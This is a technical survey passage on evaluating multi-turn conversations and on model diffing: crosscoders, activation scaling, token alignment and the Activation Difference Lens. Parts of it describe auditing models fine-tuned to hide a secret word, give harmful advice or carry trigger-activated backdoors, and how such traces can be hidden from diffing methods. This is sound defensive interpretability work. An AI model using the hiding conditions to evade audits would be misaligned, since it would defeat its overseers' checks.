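A compromise is to fix only the user's messages and let each model write its own replies, but the conversation can then stop making sense. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from restaurant booking. The system under test asked about the part of town, and the recorded user replied "Expensive would be great," because the question in the original conversation had been about price.

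They compared three booking systems on recorded user messages and then with a simulated user that reacted to each reply:

| System | Success with recorded messages | Success with simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| MTTOD | 85.4% | 91.0% |
| UBAR | 82.8% | 92.0% |
| PPTOD | 79.9% | 86.2% |

MTTOD led by 2.6 points with the recorded messages, while UBAR led by 1.0 with the simulated user. Neither lead is large, so the reversal could be chance. All three systems scored higher with the simulated user, which is clearer evidence that mismatched messages had lowered their scores.

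*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly with current language models. In each scenario, a simulated user reveals requirements over several turns, and the final request tests whether the model has kept track of them. One user starts with a simple spreadsheet for tracking stock, keeps adding features until it becomes a large software project, and then asks for a schedule to build it all in about two months. The right response is to say that this timeline isn't realistic.

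On the same 200 test cases, the pass rate was 36.5% with a simulated user who reacted to the model, 35.0% with recorded user messages, and 32.5% when the model wrote only the final reply to a recorded conversation. It was 43.5% when fixed templates revealed the requirements, probably because the templates stated them more plainly.

The first three figures are close together, which might suggest that recorded histories do little harm. But the researchers then took cases where one model had passed and another had failed, and gave one model's history to the other:

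| History given to the model | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures |
|---|---|---|
| The other model's user messages | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| The other model's whole conversation up to the final reply | 62.5% | 60.4% |

Replaying models' own recorded histories to them changed only 3.6% of results when the replay used user messages and none when it used whole conversations, so random variation explains little of the effect. A model that takes over another's conversation tends to end up with the other's result, so replaying A's conversations to both models probably makes B look more like A than it is. Changes in the two directions can also cancel out, which would explain why the overall pass rates hardly moved. The models had disagreed on all the selected cases, so a smaller share of results would probably change in an ordinary sample.

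### Keeping free-running conversations comparable

Free-running tests need a user who reacts, and if that user is simulated, its behavior affects the results. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) recommends specifying and validating the simulated user before testing any agent with it. In TurnFlow, a simulator that was free to decide what to reveal often ended the task too early or got sidetracked before the final request. In the final version, a language model interprets the tested model's last reply. Fixed rules then decide how the user reacts, for example by correcting the model or supplying missing information, and a language model words the message.

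Replacing the language model behind this simulator changed each tested model's pass rate by at most 4%. This suggests that the overall results are fairly stable, but the two best models, at 59.6% and 58.8%, were so close that a different simulator could easily have reversed their order. A simulator can also be consistent without behaving like real users. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tests whether simulated users lead to the same evaluations as people, which no earlier benchmark had done systematically.

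In an adaptive audit, an auditor chooses each question based on the last answer, so the two models will get different questions. The auditor may press much harder on a model that resists than on one that gives in at once. The comparison is still meaningful if the goal, the rules for choosing questions and the maximum number of turns are the same for both. It then estimates how well each model resists that auditor, and the gap between the models might be different with another auditor. For agent tasks, the files, tools and permissions should also start out the same, since each agent's actions will change them.

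Free-running tests can still be paired by scenario. Each model starts from the same opening several times, and the analyst averages its results for each scenario before taking the difference. To find where a gap arises, the analyst can then stop some of the conversations midway and have each model continue both its own conversation and the other model's, as in the TurnFlow exchange of histories. Like related prompts, turns in the same conversation don't count as separate evidence. Kirgis and colleagues held 14 conversations of 20 turns in each condition, which is closer to 14 observations than to 280.

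## Matching tokens and scaling activations before comparing model internals

Diverging conversations are less of a problem when comparing model internals, because a researcher can run the same finished text through both models, whoever wrote it. Both models then read the same tokens in the same order. The researcher still has to make sure that each pair of activations belongs to the same piece of text and that the two models' activations are on comparable scales.

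### The same text at the same positions

If two models share an architecture and a tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), a researcher can subtract their activations position by position:

$$\delta_j(x)=h_j^{\text{ft}}(x)-h_j^{\text{base}}(x).$$

Here $h_j(x)$ is the activation at position $j$ of text $x$, at one chosen layer, in the fine-tuned or the base model. In most language models, a token's activation depends on the text before it but not on the text after it. If the software adds a beginning-of-text marker for only one model, every later token in that model has a different context and moves by one position, so subtracting activations position by position compares different tokens. Running the same checkpoint through both halves of the software catches such errors, because the difference should be zero everywhere.

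The choice of text matters even when both models are given the same text, because a fine-tuned model can look almost unchanged on web text alone. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B. The two versions had similar activations at every depth on web text, but their later layers differed on instructions. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured a similar effect in models fine-tuned to hide a secret word in a guessing game. The fine-tuned models' activations were roughly three to five times as far from the original model's on prompts about the game as on neutral prompts.

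For conversations, the researcher also has to choose where the responses come from. Responses written by the chat model are often improbable under the base model, so part of the difference may come from how unexpected the text is. Text written by the base model has the opposite problem, and it may rarely include the situations that chat training targeted. The researcher can use equal amounts of both and report the results for each separately, or use text from another source, such as web pages or a third model's conversations, which favours neither model but may be unusual for both.

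In one study, the choice of conversations made little difference. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B on 512 conversations whose responses the chat model had written. The trends were the same on 700,000 tokens from a public collection of conversations with other models.

Position within a response mattered more. The gap between the two models' next-token predictions was more than three times as large over the first nine tokens as over whole responses, so an average over long responses mostly reflects tokens on which the models hardly differ.

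### Chat templates and tokens the base model never learned

A base model may never have seen a chat template's special tokens in training, so even when both models get the template, only the chat model has learned to interpret it. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3 1.7B produces gibberish when its prompt contains the template. The researchers therefore gave the base model plain prompts and the chat model formatted ones. On prompts about introspection, the word "philosophy" appeared in fewer than 9% of the base model's answers and in 34% of the chat model's. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison does not separate the effects of further training and the template.

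Input mismatch also affects comparisons of internals. Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the two Gemma models and found that 40% of its chat-only latents, which have almost no direction in the base model, fire mainly on template tokens. This could mean that much of the chat model's chat-specific computation happens on those tokens, or only that the base model's activations on unfamiliar tokens don't match anything well.

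They also ran a causal test. They took the base model's middle-layer activations, replaced only those at template tokens with the chat model's, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. Over the first nine tokens of a response, this closed roughly half of the gap to the real chat model's predictions, about as much as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents they tested. The template positions therefore matter for chat behaviour. But the replacement also removes any disruption the unfamiliar tokens caused in the base model, so the test cannot fully separate the two explanations.

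Researchers can avoid unfamiliar tokens by using a plain format for both models. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* describes a crosscoder for the same two Gemma models, trained on conversations with ordinary "User" and "Assistant" labels because the official template often broke the base model. The researchers decided against using the template for the chat model alone because the two models would then have had different preceding tokens. They also suspected that their crosscoder would miss some chat-specific features that fire mostly on the template's special tokens. In their crosscoder, 1.6% of latents were classed as chat-only, compared with 4.3% in a similar crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained with the template. Minder and colleagues think the missing template and the smaller dictionary could both have contributed to the difference.

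For Llama models, whose template tokens have very unusual starting vectors, Minder and colleagues replaced several of these tokens with ordinary ones, such as line breaks and hash signs. This keeps the conversation layout and gives both models tokens they were trained on, but the chat model no longer receives exactly the format it was trained on. With any of these choices, reporting results for template tokens separately shows how much a finding depends on them.

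A mismatch in format sometimes weakens one conclusion and leaves another intact. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Both versions received the same wording, but only the tuned one received it in the template. The two versions shared seven of the ten heads with the strongest effects in an early group, and nine of the ten in a late group. A mismatch would tend to reduce this overlap, so the overlap is good evidence that the mechanism existed before instruction tuning. The early heads' effect was also more than twice as strong in the tuned model (0.116 against 0.051), but the template could account for some of that increase.

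### Outliers at the first token

The norm of an activation is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A few activations have enormous norms because one or more entries are extremely large. These "massive activations" often exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude and appear only in intermediate layers, according to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). Most researchers also collect activations for model diffing from intermediate layers, because they expect the richest representations there.

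Unusually large activation norms often occur at the first token. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) found norms up to ten times the median in Qwen3 8B, especially at the first position. Because squared error grows with the square of the norm, a token with ten times the median norm counts 100 times as much as a typical one. In a text of 1,000 tokens, it would account for about 9% of the total squared norm. A crosscoder trained on such data could waste some of its capacity reconstructing a single, nearly constant vector.

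The open-source replication handled this by dropping the first token of every text. Jiralerspong and Bricken excluded any activation whose norm was more than twice the median norm in its training batch, which also removes outliers at other positions. This filter should drop both activations in a pair if either exceeds the threshold, since dropping only one would leave the other without a match.

Outliers distort a subtraction less if both models have them in the same place. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest activation in Qwen2.5 7B was 13,248 before instruction tuning and 13,312 after it. If both values belong to the same entry at the same token, subtracting them leaves 64, which could still be larger than the differences a researcher is looking for.

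### Aligning tokens between different tokenizers

Models from different families often split the same text into different tokens, so the fifth token in one may not correspond to the fifth in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken solved this by matching the text the tokens represent. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B with a version of Qwen3 8B trained by DeepSeek. Each comparison used 100 million aligned pairs of activations.

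The procedure moves through both token sequences together, skipping spaces and special tokens, and compares the text of the next token in each. If the texts differ, it adds the next token to whichever text is shorter, repeating until the two match. Suppose one model has a single token for "1989" and the other has "198" followed by "9". The procedure adds "9" to "198" to match "1989", then pairs the activation at "1989" with the activation at "9", the last token of the matching stretch.

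Using the last token makes sense because its activation can draw on all the earlier tokens. But the match is imperfect, since one model's last token is the whole year and the other's is only the year's final digit. A latent for single digits could look specific to the second model only because of how its tokenizer splits numbers.

In a test on 1,000 texts, the procedure aligned 99.2% for the first pair of models and 99.1% for the second. When it can't find a match, it keeps the pairs it has already made and skips the rest of the text. Most failures involved special characters such as curly quotation marks and emoji. Of the 17 failures across both pairs of models, 14 were in conversations, so the missing data are not a random sample. With so few failures, the bias is probably small.

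Skipping special tokens may have a larger effect. They have to be skipped because different templates share no tokens, but if template tokens matter as much in these models as in Gemma, the comparison leaves out some of the most distinctive positions. Later tokens can still carry information from the template, so skipping its tokens doesn't entirely remove its influence.

Models from different families may also have activations of different lengths, such as 2,880 numbers in GPT-OSS 20B and 4,096 in the DeepSeek model. Researchers then can't subtract one model's activations from the other's, even when the tokens match, which is why Jiralerspong and Bricken used a crosscoder. They took activations from the middle layers of both models, which fits the finding in *Layers at Similar Depths* that different models have similar activations at similar relative depths.

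### The Activation Difference Lens

With the same text and matched positions, even a simple average of activation differences can be very informative. In October 2025, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduced the Activation Difference Lens, a method for finding out what a model was fine-tuned on without access to the training data:

1. Run the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, and collect the activations at the first five tokens from the middle layer.
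2. Subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average over the texts. This gives one vector $\bar\delta_j$ for each of the five positions.
3. Translate each vector into words. The logit lens does this by applying the model's output layer to the vector directly. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of the vector into a prompt that repeats tokens, and records which token the model predicts next.
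4. Add a scaled copy of the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated prompts. This is called steering, and it exaggerates whatever the vector represents.

One of the test models had learned to give risky financial advice. Patchscope produced words such as "stocks", "investments" and "high". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model instead wrote about tripling the risk and doubling returns.

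Both models read the same texts, and those texts had nothing to do with finance, so neither a difference in inputs nor the topic can explain the signal. The average difference must therefore reflect something the fine-tuned model adds to its activations almost regardless of what it reads.

The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from made-up documents, and six had learned harmful advice in one field, which also made them behave badly in others. Six more had learned to hide a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. For each model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words from Patchscope were relevant to the fine-tuning, counting only the best of the five positions.

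To avoid relying on their own interpretation, they gave the words and steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5, which wrote a description of the fine-tuning. Another model graded the description from 1 to 5. A comparison agent received only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts. Both agents could also send a limited number of new prompts to the base and fine-tuned models.

| Information given to the agent | New prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
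|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation Difference Lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 usually requires only the broad topic of the fine-tuning, while a 4 requires specific details. So the method is very good at identifying the topic, but much less reliable for finding exactly what the model learned.

In a harder version of the test, the researchers replaced the original chat model with its base model, so the difference included all of chat training as well as the later fine-tuning on false facts. The trace of the fine-tuning was weaker, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. The short fine-tuning on one topic left a trace that was easier to read than that of the much broader chat training.

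The trace generally became weaker at later positions in the text, up to the 128th token, but did not disappear. Dropping the first few tokens to avoid outliers would therefore remove some of the most useful data for this method.

### Why the trace appears and when it is missing

The researchers suspected overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its training error by always assuming that the text is about baking. To test this, they removed the difference along $\bar\delta$ and left the rest of the activation alone. With $P$ as the projection onto $\bar\delta$, which keeps only the part of a vector that lies in that direction, the new activation is

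$$\tilde h^{\text{ft}}=P\,h^{\text{base}}+(I-P)\,h^{\text{ft}}.$$

This made all three models the researchers tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. On ordinary text, it made the Qwen and Llama models slightly better, as expected if they had overfit. The Gemma model became slightly worse, but it also became worse when the researchers replaced activations along unrelated directions, which suggests that its representations had shifted more generally.

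Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 examples about false facts and added up to 80,000 pieces of web text. Adding 4,000 pieces reduced the trace considerably. When the amounts were equal, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 for any model. In Llama 3.2 1B, however, the smallest addition also made the model learn the false facts less well, so weaker learning may explain part of the weaker trace.

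Ordinary chat training by itself left little or no detectable trace, so failing to find a trace is weak evidence that two models are the same. The result also limits what researchers can learn from narrowly fine-tuned test models, because a diffing method that does well on them may be detecting an unusually obvious trace that broader training wouldn't produce.

*Diff Mining* later took another approach to the same kind of difference, comparing the scores that the two models give each possible next token on general web text. In its simplest form, it counts how often each token is among those whose scores changed the most. Counting large changes instead of adding up their sizes keeps a few extreme positions from determining the result. Both models have the same vocabulary, so their outputs need no further alignment.

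In October 2026, Blasi Núñez and colleagues applied a natural language autoencoder to the differences between original chat models and versions trained to hide a secret word. The autoencoder is a pair of models, in which one describes an activation in words and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The secret word appeared in the descriptions most reliably at template and system-prompt tokens before the user's text. These tokens are the same in every conversation, so the user's prompt cannot affect the differences there. The template is also less of a problem here than in a comparison with a base model, because both models were trained on it.

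Most of the hidden words appeared much more often in the descriptions for the model trained on them than in those for the other models. But "book" appeared often in the descriptions for all the models, so its presence reveals little about any one of them.

They also compared their method with the Activation Difference Lens on three models trained to give harmful advice. The Activation Difference Lens received an average grade of 3.55, their method 2.67, and an agent that could only send prompts to the models 1.80. Three models are too few for a firm ranking, but their method is not a general improvement over the Activation Difference Lens.

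The most serious limitation is that these methods need the difference between the models to show up on ordinary text. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared methods for finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger. On ordinary backdoored models, comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method they tried. But when training had kept a model close to its base model on prompts without the trigger, comparing activations and outputs on those prompts largely failed. Comparing the weights directly still worked in those cases but failed in others.

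### Putting two models on the same scale

Even perfectly matched activations can have very different norms. This matters when training a crosscoder, because a typical objective adds the squared errors in rebuilding the two models' activations:

$$\|x_A-\hat x_A\|^2+\|x_B-\hat x_B\|^2.$$

Here $\hat x$ is the rebuilt activation. If model B's activations are three times larger than model A's, an error of the same relative size counts nine times as much. Training will then favour latents that describe B well, and A may seem to have fewer concepts of its own.

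A common remedy is to multiply a whole dataset of activations by one constant, chosen so that the average norm is $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in an activation. A typical entry then has a size of about 1. This remedy comes from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, which described it in April 2024 as a way to make the penalty for using many latents comparable across models of different sizes. When two models are compared, each needs its own constant, because a shared one would leave the ratio between their average norms unchanged.

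Jiralerspong and Bricken instead scaled both models to a median norm of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_1+d_2}{2}},$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the lengths of the two models' activations. For GPT-OSS 20B and the DeepSeek model, with 2,880 and 4,096 entries, the two rules give different targets:

| | GPT-OSS 20B | DeepSeek model | Ratio of squared norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average norm of $\sqrt{d}$ | 53.7 | 64.0 | 1.42 |
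| Median norm of $\sqrt{(d_1+d_2)/2}$ | 59.1 | 59.1 | 1.00 |

Under the first rule, an error of the same relative size counts 42% more in the DeepSeek model because its activations have more entries. This is reasonable if every entry should have equal weight. The second rule gives the two models equal weight, which is usually better for a comparison. For models of the same width, the two targets are identical.

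The median is also safer than the mean when there are outliers. Suppose two models have the same activations, except that in one of them the first token's norm is ten times the usual size. In a 20-token text, this raises that model's mean norm by 45% but leaves its median unchanged. Scaling both models to the same mean would make its ordinary activations 31% smaller than those of the other model, creating a difference that wasn't there.

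Researchers should also estimate the scaling constants on matched texts. If they estimate the base model's norm on web pages and the chat model's on conversations, differences between the texts become part of the scaling and affect every later result.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues go further and scale every vector to a norm of $\sqrt{d}$, because norms vary across models, positions and fine-tuned versions. This removes differences in size between tokens as well as between models. Scaling an activation difference this way also removes its size, so a tiny, noisy change and a large one enter the autoencoder with the same norm. Researchers who do this should report the original size alongside the description.

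Scaling activations corrects only their size. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) describes an attempt to translate activations from one language model and insert them into another. The receiving model's own activations had an average norm of 68.70, about 80 times the translated vectors' average of 0.85. Scaling the vectors up removed this mismatch but recovered only a small part of the lost performance. Accuracy remained more than eight percentage points lower than without the insertion, probably because the vectors' directions were still wrong.

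### How scale affects the relative decoder norm

The usual way to classify a crosscoder's latents is to compare the lengths of each latent's two directions. Let $b$ be the norm of the direction in the base model and $c$ the norm in the chat model. Minder and colleagues use the relative decoder norm

$$\Delta=\frac12\left(1+\frac{c-b}{\max(c,b)}\right).$$

The score is 0 if the latent has no direction in the chat model, 0.5 if both directions are equally long, and 1 if the latent has no direction in the base model. Latents count as base-only at scores up to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only from 0.9 up.

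Suppose a concept is the same in both models, but all the chat model's activations are 1.25 times larger. The crosscoder uses one strength per latent for both models, so it has to make the chat direction 1.25 times longer to rebuild the larger activations. With $b=1$ and $c=1.25$, the score is

$$\Delta=\frac12\left(1+\frac{0.25}{1.25}\right)=0.60.$$

This is at the very edge of the shared range. If the researcher rescales the activations before training, both directions have the same length and the score is 0.50. The same difference in scale also moves other latents:

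| True ratio of $c$ to $b$ | Score on equal scales | Score if the chat model's activations are 1.25 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 (base-only) | 0.125 (unclassified) |
| 1 | 0.50 (shared) | 0.60 (shared) |
| 1.25 | 0.60 (shared) | 0.68 (unclassified) |
| 4 | 0.875 (unclassified) | 0.90 (chat-only) |

All the scores move towards the chat model, so the number of chat-only latents can grow while the number of base-only latents falls. Minder and colleagues saw such a shift in Gemma 2 2B, where the chat model had larger norms. The open-source replication found about 225 chat-only and 60 base-only latents, and the researchers didn't know why the numbers were so uneven. A difference in scale could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it, since it reclassifies only latents that are already close to a boundary. A shared concept would need a chat direction five times as long as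 its base direction to count as chat-only. Training itself can also produce false chat-only latents, but that is a separate problem.

Scores from different papers may also be on different scales. Jiralerspong and Bricken define the relative decoder norm as one model's norm divided by the sum of both. With this formula, the concept with $c=1.25$ and $b=1$ scores 0.56 instead of 0.60, and a direction five times as long in one model as in the other scores 0.83 instead of 0.90. A threshold chosen for one formula doesn't work for the other.

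### When rescaling removes a real change

Chat training can itself enlarge norms, and whether rescaling then hides a real change depends on how the model uses the norm. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) gives the structure of a common design, in which each layer normalises its input before computing an update:

$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+F_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1})).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is the layer's computation. The normalisation removes the input's scale, but the layer adds its update to the unnormalised activation.

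If fine-tuning made the starting vectors and every update 1.25 times larger, each layer would compute the same thing as before, apart from scale. The model normalises the final activation before turning it into predictions, so its predictions wouldn't change. Rescaling the activations would then remove only a difference that doesn't affect what the model does.

But suppose only the early layers' contributions grew, so that the activation entering layer 14 is 1.25 times larger while the later updates are the same size as before. Relative to that activation, each later update is then 80% of its former size. This can change the model's answers, even though the activation at layer 14 has the same direction as in the base model. Rescaling at that layer would hide the change, as would a CKA score, which ignores overall scale.

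Rescaling can also create apparent changes when the growth is uneven. If a few concepts grow enough to make the average norm 1.25 times larger, dividing all of the chat model's activations by 1.25 shrinks the concepts that didn't change. Their decoder vectors become 0.8 times as long as in the base model, and their relative decoder norm falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

It is therefore best to rescale the activations for training so that both models have equal weight, but also to report the two scaling constants and compute a second set of scores with the directions multiplied back to their original sizes. If a latent counts as chat-only in only one set, its classification depends on the scaling. A more direct test is to shrink the chat model's activations at the chosen layer to the base model's typical norm, run the later layers, and see whether the answers change. If they do, the larger norm is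 part of the model effect.

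## Telling new features from artifacts in crosscoder comparisons

Even with matched tokens and equal scales, a crosscoder can make a concept that both models share look unique to one of them. The main cause is the part of its training objective that keeps the number of active latents small. Tests now exist that expose many of these false differences, and newer kinds of crosscoder are meant to pick up more of the real ones.

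### How a crosscoder marks a latent as new

A crosscoder's encoder reads both models' activations together. On input $x$, it gives latent $j$ the strength

$$f_j(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}(x)+e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x)+b_j\right).$$

The vectors $e_j$ and the constant $b_j$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same strengths, each with its own directions (and a constant, omitted here):

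$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}},\qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

The original version, known as the L1 crosscoder, minimises

$$\|h^{\text{base}}-\tilde h^{\text{base}}\|^2+\|h^{\text{chat}}-\tilde h^{\text{chat}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right).$$

The last term is the L1 penalty, which discourages the crosscoder from using many latents at once. It adds the lengths of each latent's two directions separately, which pushes latents towards belonging to one model. Suppose a latent's direction has length 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model. Dropping the base direction lowers the penalty by 0.15. If the penalty used the length of both directions joined into one vector, dropping the base direction would lower it by only about 0.01.

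Anthropic researchers introduced crosscoders in 2024 and suggested that a latent with no direction in the base model represents a concept that fine-tuning added. Minder and colleagues found two ways this interpretation can be wrong.

### Complete Shrinkage

The penalty can shrink a direction all the way to zero although the model does have the concept. Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage. It shows up with just one latent and one input. Let $c$ be the size of a concept in a model's activation, and $d$ the size of the latent's contribution to the rebuilt activation. With a penalty weight of 0.4, training minimises

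$$(c-d)^2+0.4d.$$

The minimum is at $d=c-0.2$, or at zero if $c$ is below 0.2. A concept of size 1.0 in the chat model therefore keeps a contribution of 0.8. If the same concept has size 0.15 in the base model, its contribution there is zero, so it looks as if it doesn't exist in that model. Ignoring it adds 0.15² = 0.0225 to the error, while representing it fully would add 0.06 to the penalty.

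In this case the label "chat-only" is still defensible, because the concept really is much weaker in the base model. Its relative decoder norm would be 0.925 without the penalty, already above the cutoff of 0.9. But the penalty subtracts the same amount from both models, so it can badly distort weak concepts:

| Size in chat model | Size in base model | Score without penalty | Score with penalty | True ratio, base to chat |
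|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.925 (chat-only) | 1.00 (chat-only) | 0.15 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.85 (unclassified) | 0.94 (chat-only) | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.60 (shared) | 1.00 (chat-only) | 0.80 |

The concept in the last row is almost as strong in the base model as in the chat model, but it gets the most extreme score possible.

### Latent Decoupling

Sometimes a crosscoder represents the concept in both models but splits it between two latents, one for each model, which is called Latent Decoupling. Suppose the concept's direction has length 1 in both models. A shared latent of strength 1 has an L1 penalty of $\lambda(1+1)=2\lambda$. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each of strength 1, have a combined penalty of $\lambda(1+0)+\lambda(0+1)$, which is also $2\lambda$. Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well, so the L1 loss doesn't favor the shared latent.

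The split can even require fewer latents when the two models use a concept on partly different inputs. For example, both models might use a refusal concept on violent requests, while only the chat model uses it on medical questions and only the base model uses it in fictional dialogue. An accurate dictionary would need three latents, one for the overlap and one for each model's own uses. The L1 crosscoder can reach the same loss with two, one per model, which leaves room in the dictionary for another latent. The "chat-only" latent is then also active on violent requests, where the base model has the concept too.

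Minder and colleagues found signs of this in a crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In 109 pairs, a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, and in some they almost never overlapped. Such pairs may reflect a real change in when the model uses a concept, but the concept itself isn't new.

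### Checking a latent with Latent Scaling

To detect both failures, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. It takes a latent's direction in the chat model and asks how much of it is needed to explain each model's activations:

$$\beta_j^m=\underset{\beta}{\operatorname{argmin}}\sum_i\left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^m(x_i)\right\|^2,\qquad \nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}.$$

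Here $m$ is the base or the chat model. The ratio $\nu_j$ is near 0 for a latent specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. In the first row of the table above, the chat direction has shrunk to 0.8. The best multiplier is 1.0/0.8 = 1.25 for the chat model and 0.15/0.8 ≈ 0.19 for the base model. Dividing the base multiplier by the chat multiplier cancels the shrinkage and gives the true ratio of 0.15.

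To find out why a latent is misleading, they compute the ratio for two other targets:

- The error ratio uses what remains of each activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. A high value suggests Complete Shrinkage, because the concept is in the base model but no latent accounts for it.
- The reconstruction ratio uses the rebuilt activations. A high value suggests Latent Decoupling, because other latents are already rebuilding the concept in the base model.

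They call a latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The concept with a ratio of 0.15 would pass, so a "chat-specific" concept can still be partly present in the base model. The concepts with ratios of 0.30 and 0.80 would fail.

### L1 and BatchTopK compared

Both failures come from the L1 penalty, so Minder and colleagues also trained a crosscoder that uses BatchTopK instead. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest latents in a batch of inputs, $k$ per input on average, and sets the rest to zero. It ranks each latent by its strength multiplied by the summed lengths of its two directions. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a useful direction towards zero, and splitting a shared concept wastes a place because it uses two instead of one.

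Both crosscoders had 73,728 latents, about 100 of them active per token. On the two Gemma models, the L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, and Latent Scaling exposed 67% of them as false, with a ratio above 0.6. The BatchTopK crosscoder produced only 134, of which one was false. They repeated the comparison on two more pairs of base and chat models and on two models with more specialised fine-tuning:

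| Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned-only latents, L1 | False | Fine-tuned-only latents, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

BatchTopK has fewer chat-only latents because the cutoff on the relative decoder norm is strict, which doesn't mean that it misses more of the real ones. On Gemma, its crosscoder had 301 latents with a ratio below 0.2, compared with 13 for L1. The zeros in the last two rows are also weak evidence that nothing changed, because 13 latents in the medical comparison had ratios below 0.2.

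Many of the BatchTopK latents were easy to interpret. One was strongly active on "The Eiffel tower is in Texas" and inactive when Paris replaced Texas. Another responded much more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?" When the researchers added a latent for harmful requests to the chat model's activations, the model at first refused to explain how to make cheese.

### Do chat-specific latents affect behaviour?

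Latent Scaling could in principle favour latents that fit the activations well but have little effect on the model's answers. Minder and colleagues therefore used the same kind of test as for template tokens, known as patching. This time they added the chat contributions of a set $S$ of latents to the base model's activation before running the chat model's remaining layers:

$$h_S(x)=h^{\text{base}}(x)+\sum_{j\in S}f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

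KL divergence measured how far the predictions were from the real chat model's. It is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If a set of latents matters for chat behaviour, adding it should lower the divergence.

One experiment split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms into two halves by norm. On the first few tokens of a response, the top half lowered the divergence by 50% and the bottom half by only 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher norms did about as well as the other half, or worse. But when the L1 latents were ranked by Latent Scaling instead, the top half came close to the BatchTopK result. So the L1 crosscoder had learned much of the same information, and only its norms were misleading.

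This is good evidence for the BatchTopK ranking but not for the 0.9 cutoff, because only 134 of the 1,588 latents in the top half counted as chat-only.

Even the full dictionary misses much of the difference between the base and chat models. Switching the whole reconstruction from base to chat lowered the divergence by 78% on early tokens but by only 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct was slightly more useful for lowering the divergence than the part it did reconstruct. An auditor who reads only the latents could miss differences that matter for behaviour.

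Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, questioned whether a crosscoder is needed. They trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations. In the patching test, the autoencoder's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. A version with only 2,304 latents reached 82%, so a larger dictionary doesn't explain the advantage.

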